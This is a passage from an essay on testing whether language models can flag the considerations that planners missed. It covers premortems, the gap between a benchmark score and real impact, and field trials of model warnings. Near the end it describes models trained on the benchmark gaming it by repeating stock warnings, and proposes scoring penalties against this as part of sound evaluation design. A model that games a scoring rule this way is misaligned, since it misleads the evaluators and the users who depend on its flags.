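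A panel of senior academics then scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and checked which ones matched those that the real project had missed. Collins reports that the premortem teams produced more risks that scored above 70 on both scales, and were better at finding the missed ones. Answering the council officer's question requires a hidden list like this one, taken from a real case. But each team gave one joint answer, so the 101 people produced only about 20 results. The panel also knew what had gone wrong, which may have made the matching risks seem more plausible than they would have beforehand.

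Gandhi (2021) found in *Problems with Premortems* that people who imagined failing tended to blame the weather or bad luck more than their own skill or effort. A bus department doing a premortem might list fuel prices and a wet winter without mentioning when it had counted the passengers.

These results may not carry over to models, because part of the premortem's value is social. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing planning software for military air campaigns. A member who had said nothing at the long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one of the algorithms would run far too slowly on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. People on the project already knew both facts, but a model that read the project's papers might have found neither.

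Premortems may also leave no written record, which is a problem for reference lists. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that when governments use premortems, the results can leak and undermine support for a strategy, and participants can use the exercise to weaken a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and "without a written record". An investigator who later finds no mention of a concern in the files may conclude that nobody raised it, even if officials discussed it at length.

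### From a good score to a useful adviser

Suppose a model reaches 60% recall, well above human planners given the same files. It is tempting to conclude that councils using the model will have fewer failures. That conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The plans failed because of the omissions.
2. The model would raise such points in ordinary use, as it did in the test.
3. Somebody would attend to the important flag among all the others.
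4. Attending to it would change the decision.
5. Future plans will fail in ways that resemble past failures.

Even if each premise is mostly true, the combined effect can be small. Suppose 100 plans are heading for failure, each with one serious omission, and a model flags 60% of such omissions in historical tests. These figures and the ones that follow are invented but fairly generous. The rate falls to 48% because some new failures are unlike the old ones, and to 36% because officers ask less searching questions than testers do. If somebody follows up half of those 36 flags, and half of the follow-ups change the plan, nine plans change. If the change is enough to save two thirds of them, the model has prevented six failures. That may still be worthwhile, since asking takes minutes, but it is far fewer than the 60 that the test result might suggest.

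The first premise is doubtful because plans often have several faults, any of which could make them fail. If the Bangladesh nutrition project had reached husbands and mothers-in-law, many families still couldn't have afforded the food it recommended. The fourth condition for an omitted consideration doesn't help here, since it requires only that the consideration could have changed the decision, and a changed plan can fail too. Comparing failures with matched successes provides some evidence of which omissions mattered. A warning can also be worth giving even if it doesn't save the plan. If the council had moved the last bus, the hospital's staff would have got home even if the network had lost passengers everywhere else.

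Ordinary use differs from the test in both what the model receives and what the user asks. The officer may paste in only a two-page summary, or request a press release instead of a critique. An organisation can largely fix this by making the critique a routine step, with a standard question and the complete papers. The test is then close to what the organisation actually does, so the benchmark score is much more informative there than for a person who opens a chatbot the night before the vote.

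Deciding which warnings deserve attention is a harder problem. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on judging past disasters, argues that preventing the *Challenger* disaster would have required attending to every warning that looked as severe as the one about the O-rings, which would have been much more expensive than fixing the O-rings. A council that considers 40 schemes a year and receives ten warnings on each has the same problem, because only a handful of the 400 will matter and nobody knows in advance which ones.

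This objection is strongest where responding to a warning is expensive, as it is when the response is to postpone a shuttle launch. Many flags need only a cheap check first. One telephone call establishes when the hospital's evening shift ends, and GiveWell's staff spent only about half an hour for each useful criticism. A check is worth making if

$$\text{chance that it reveals a problem} \times \text{loss avoided} > \text{cost of the check}.$$

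If a flag has a 2% chance of exposing a £100,000 mistake, it is worth spending up to £2,000 to check it, which is enough for many telephone calls. Checking a vague flag is harder to justify. "Consider the needs of all user groups" doesn't point to a particular call to make, so checking it could take weeks. Testers therefore have a practical reason to mark vague flags down.

### Whether people act on what a model raises

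The fourth premise, that a warning changes the decision, fails when the people in charge hear the warning and proceed anyway, as NASA's managers did after engineers objected to the *Challenger* launch. A model's warning could be even easier to dismiss, because ignoring it won't offend a colleague.

The most relevant evidence comes from medicine. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs the clinics. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and alerts the clinician only when it detects a possible mistake, and the clinician decides what to do. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors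 than those without it.

So busy professionals do sometimes change a decision because of a model's warning. Korom and colleagues say the result depended on fitting the tool into the clinic's routine and actively encouraging clinicians to use it. They found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later reported feeling no better. Fewer recorded errors may lead to better health, but the study didn't establish that.

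People acted on advice less often when it was optional and arrived after they had finished the work. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR. A system based on language models sent comments on more than 20,000 peer reviews, pointing out vague criticisms, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The trial didn't establish how many of the comments deserved a response, so some of the other reviewers may have had good reason not to revise.

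Both groups could change course more easily than a council can. A clinician can change a prescription in seconds without asking anybody, and a reviewer can rewrite a paragraph. By the time the bus plan reaches a vote, councillors have defended it in public and the consultant has been paid. They might still revise the plan quickly, as Klein's project managers did when a premortem exposed a problem, or they might just note the flag in an appendix. Researchers could find out with a randomised trial. All the councils would run the critique, but only a random half would receive the flags before the vote, and researchers would count how many plans changed in each half. The trial wouldn't need post-mortems and would produce results within months.

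Asking early helps in any case, because a draft is easier to change than an announced policy. It also reduces the danger Miller and Rosenblum describe, that opponents will get hold of a list of weaknesses and use it against the plan. One advantage of a written list over a quiet conversation is that a council with ten dated warnings on file will find it harder to claim later that nobody could have known.

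### Will the next failure look like the last one?

Post-mortems don't always prevent repetition, because people forget old lessons or never connect them with the plan in front of them. Contradictory alerts confused a flight crew in 1996, years before the same problem arose on the 737 MAX, and wind had wrecked light suspension bridges long before Tacoma Narrows. Past failures therefore still belong in a benchmark. If organisations had learned to avoid them, a model that excelled at spotting them would be prepared for the wrong problems.

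A tester can measure how much failures repeat by taking a checklist based only on post-mortems published before, say, 2015 and scoring it against the reference lists for decisions made after that date. High recall would mean that the later failures largely repeated the earlier ones. If a model's lead over the checklist shrinks on more recent cases, its skill may depend on familiar kinds of failure. This test works only within fields with many cases. A good score on bus networks and nutrition projects is little evidence of how a model would do on a plan for something that nobody has tried before.

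### What happens if developers train on the test

Developers often train models to do better on popular benchmarks. If this one rewarded recall alone, training would teach models to write very long lists. Limiting the list to ten flags doesn't solve the problem, because the safest strategy would then be to list the worries that appear most often in post-mortems, such as unrealistic schedules, too little consultation and poor data. A model could learn these from a few hundred cases and repeat them for any plan.

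Charging for bad flags changes the incentive. Suppose each match earns one point and each flag that reviewers reject costs 0.2. A stock warning that matches 3% of the time and that reviewers reject 80% of the time has an expected value of

$$0.03 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.13,$$

so training discourages it. A specific warning that matches 15% of the time and that reviewers reject 40% of the time is worth $0.15 - 0.08 = +0.07$, so the model keeps it.

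The charge can also discourage warnings that people need. A warning that a plan might kill someone could match only 2% of the time and still be the most valuable one given. Weighting matches by severity protects such a warning. If a match earned ten points, the warning would earn 0.2 points on average before any charge. The generic checklist and matched successes also make stock warnings less rewarding, and the tester can keep some cases unpublished. Even so, models will eventually learn to produce whatever a fixed scoring rule rewards. A tester should check whether scores on the unpublished cases and the reviewers' opinion of the flags improve as fast as the headline figure.

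A list of standard worries can give false reassurance as well as waste the officer's time. Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a fault tree with branches removed judged the car less likely to fail. In the same way, a council that sees ten sensible concerns about buses, each with a sensible answer, might think it has considered everything and not look for an eleventh. Klein's procedure suggests that the officer and a few colleagues should each write down their own concerns before they see the model's, and that after reading its list they should assume something important is still missing.
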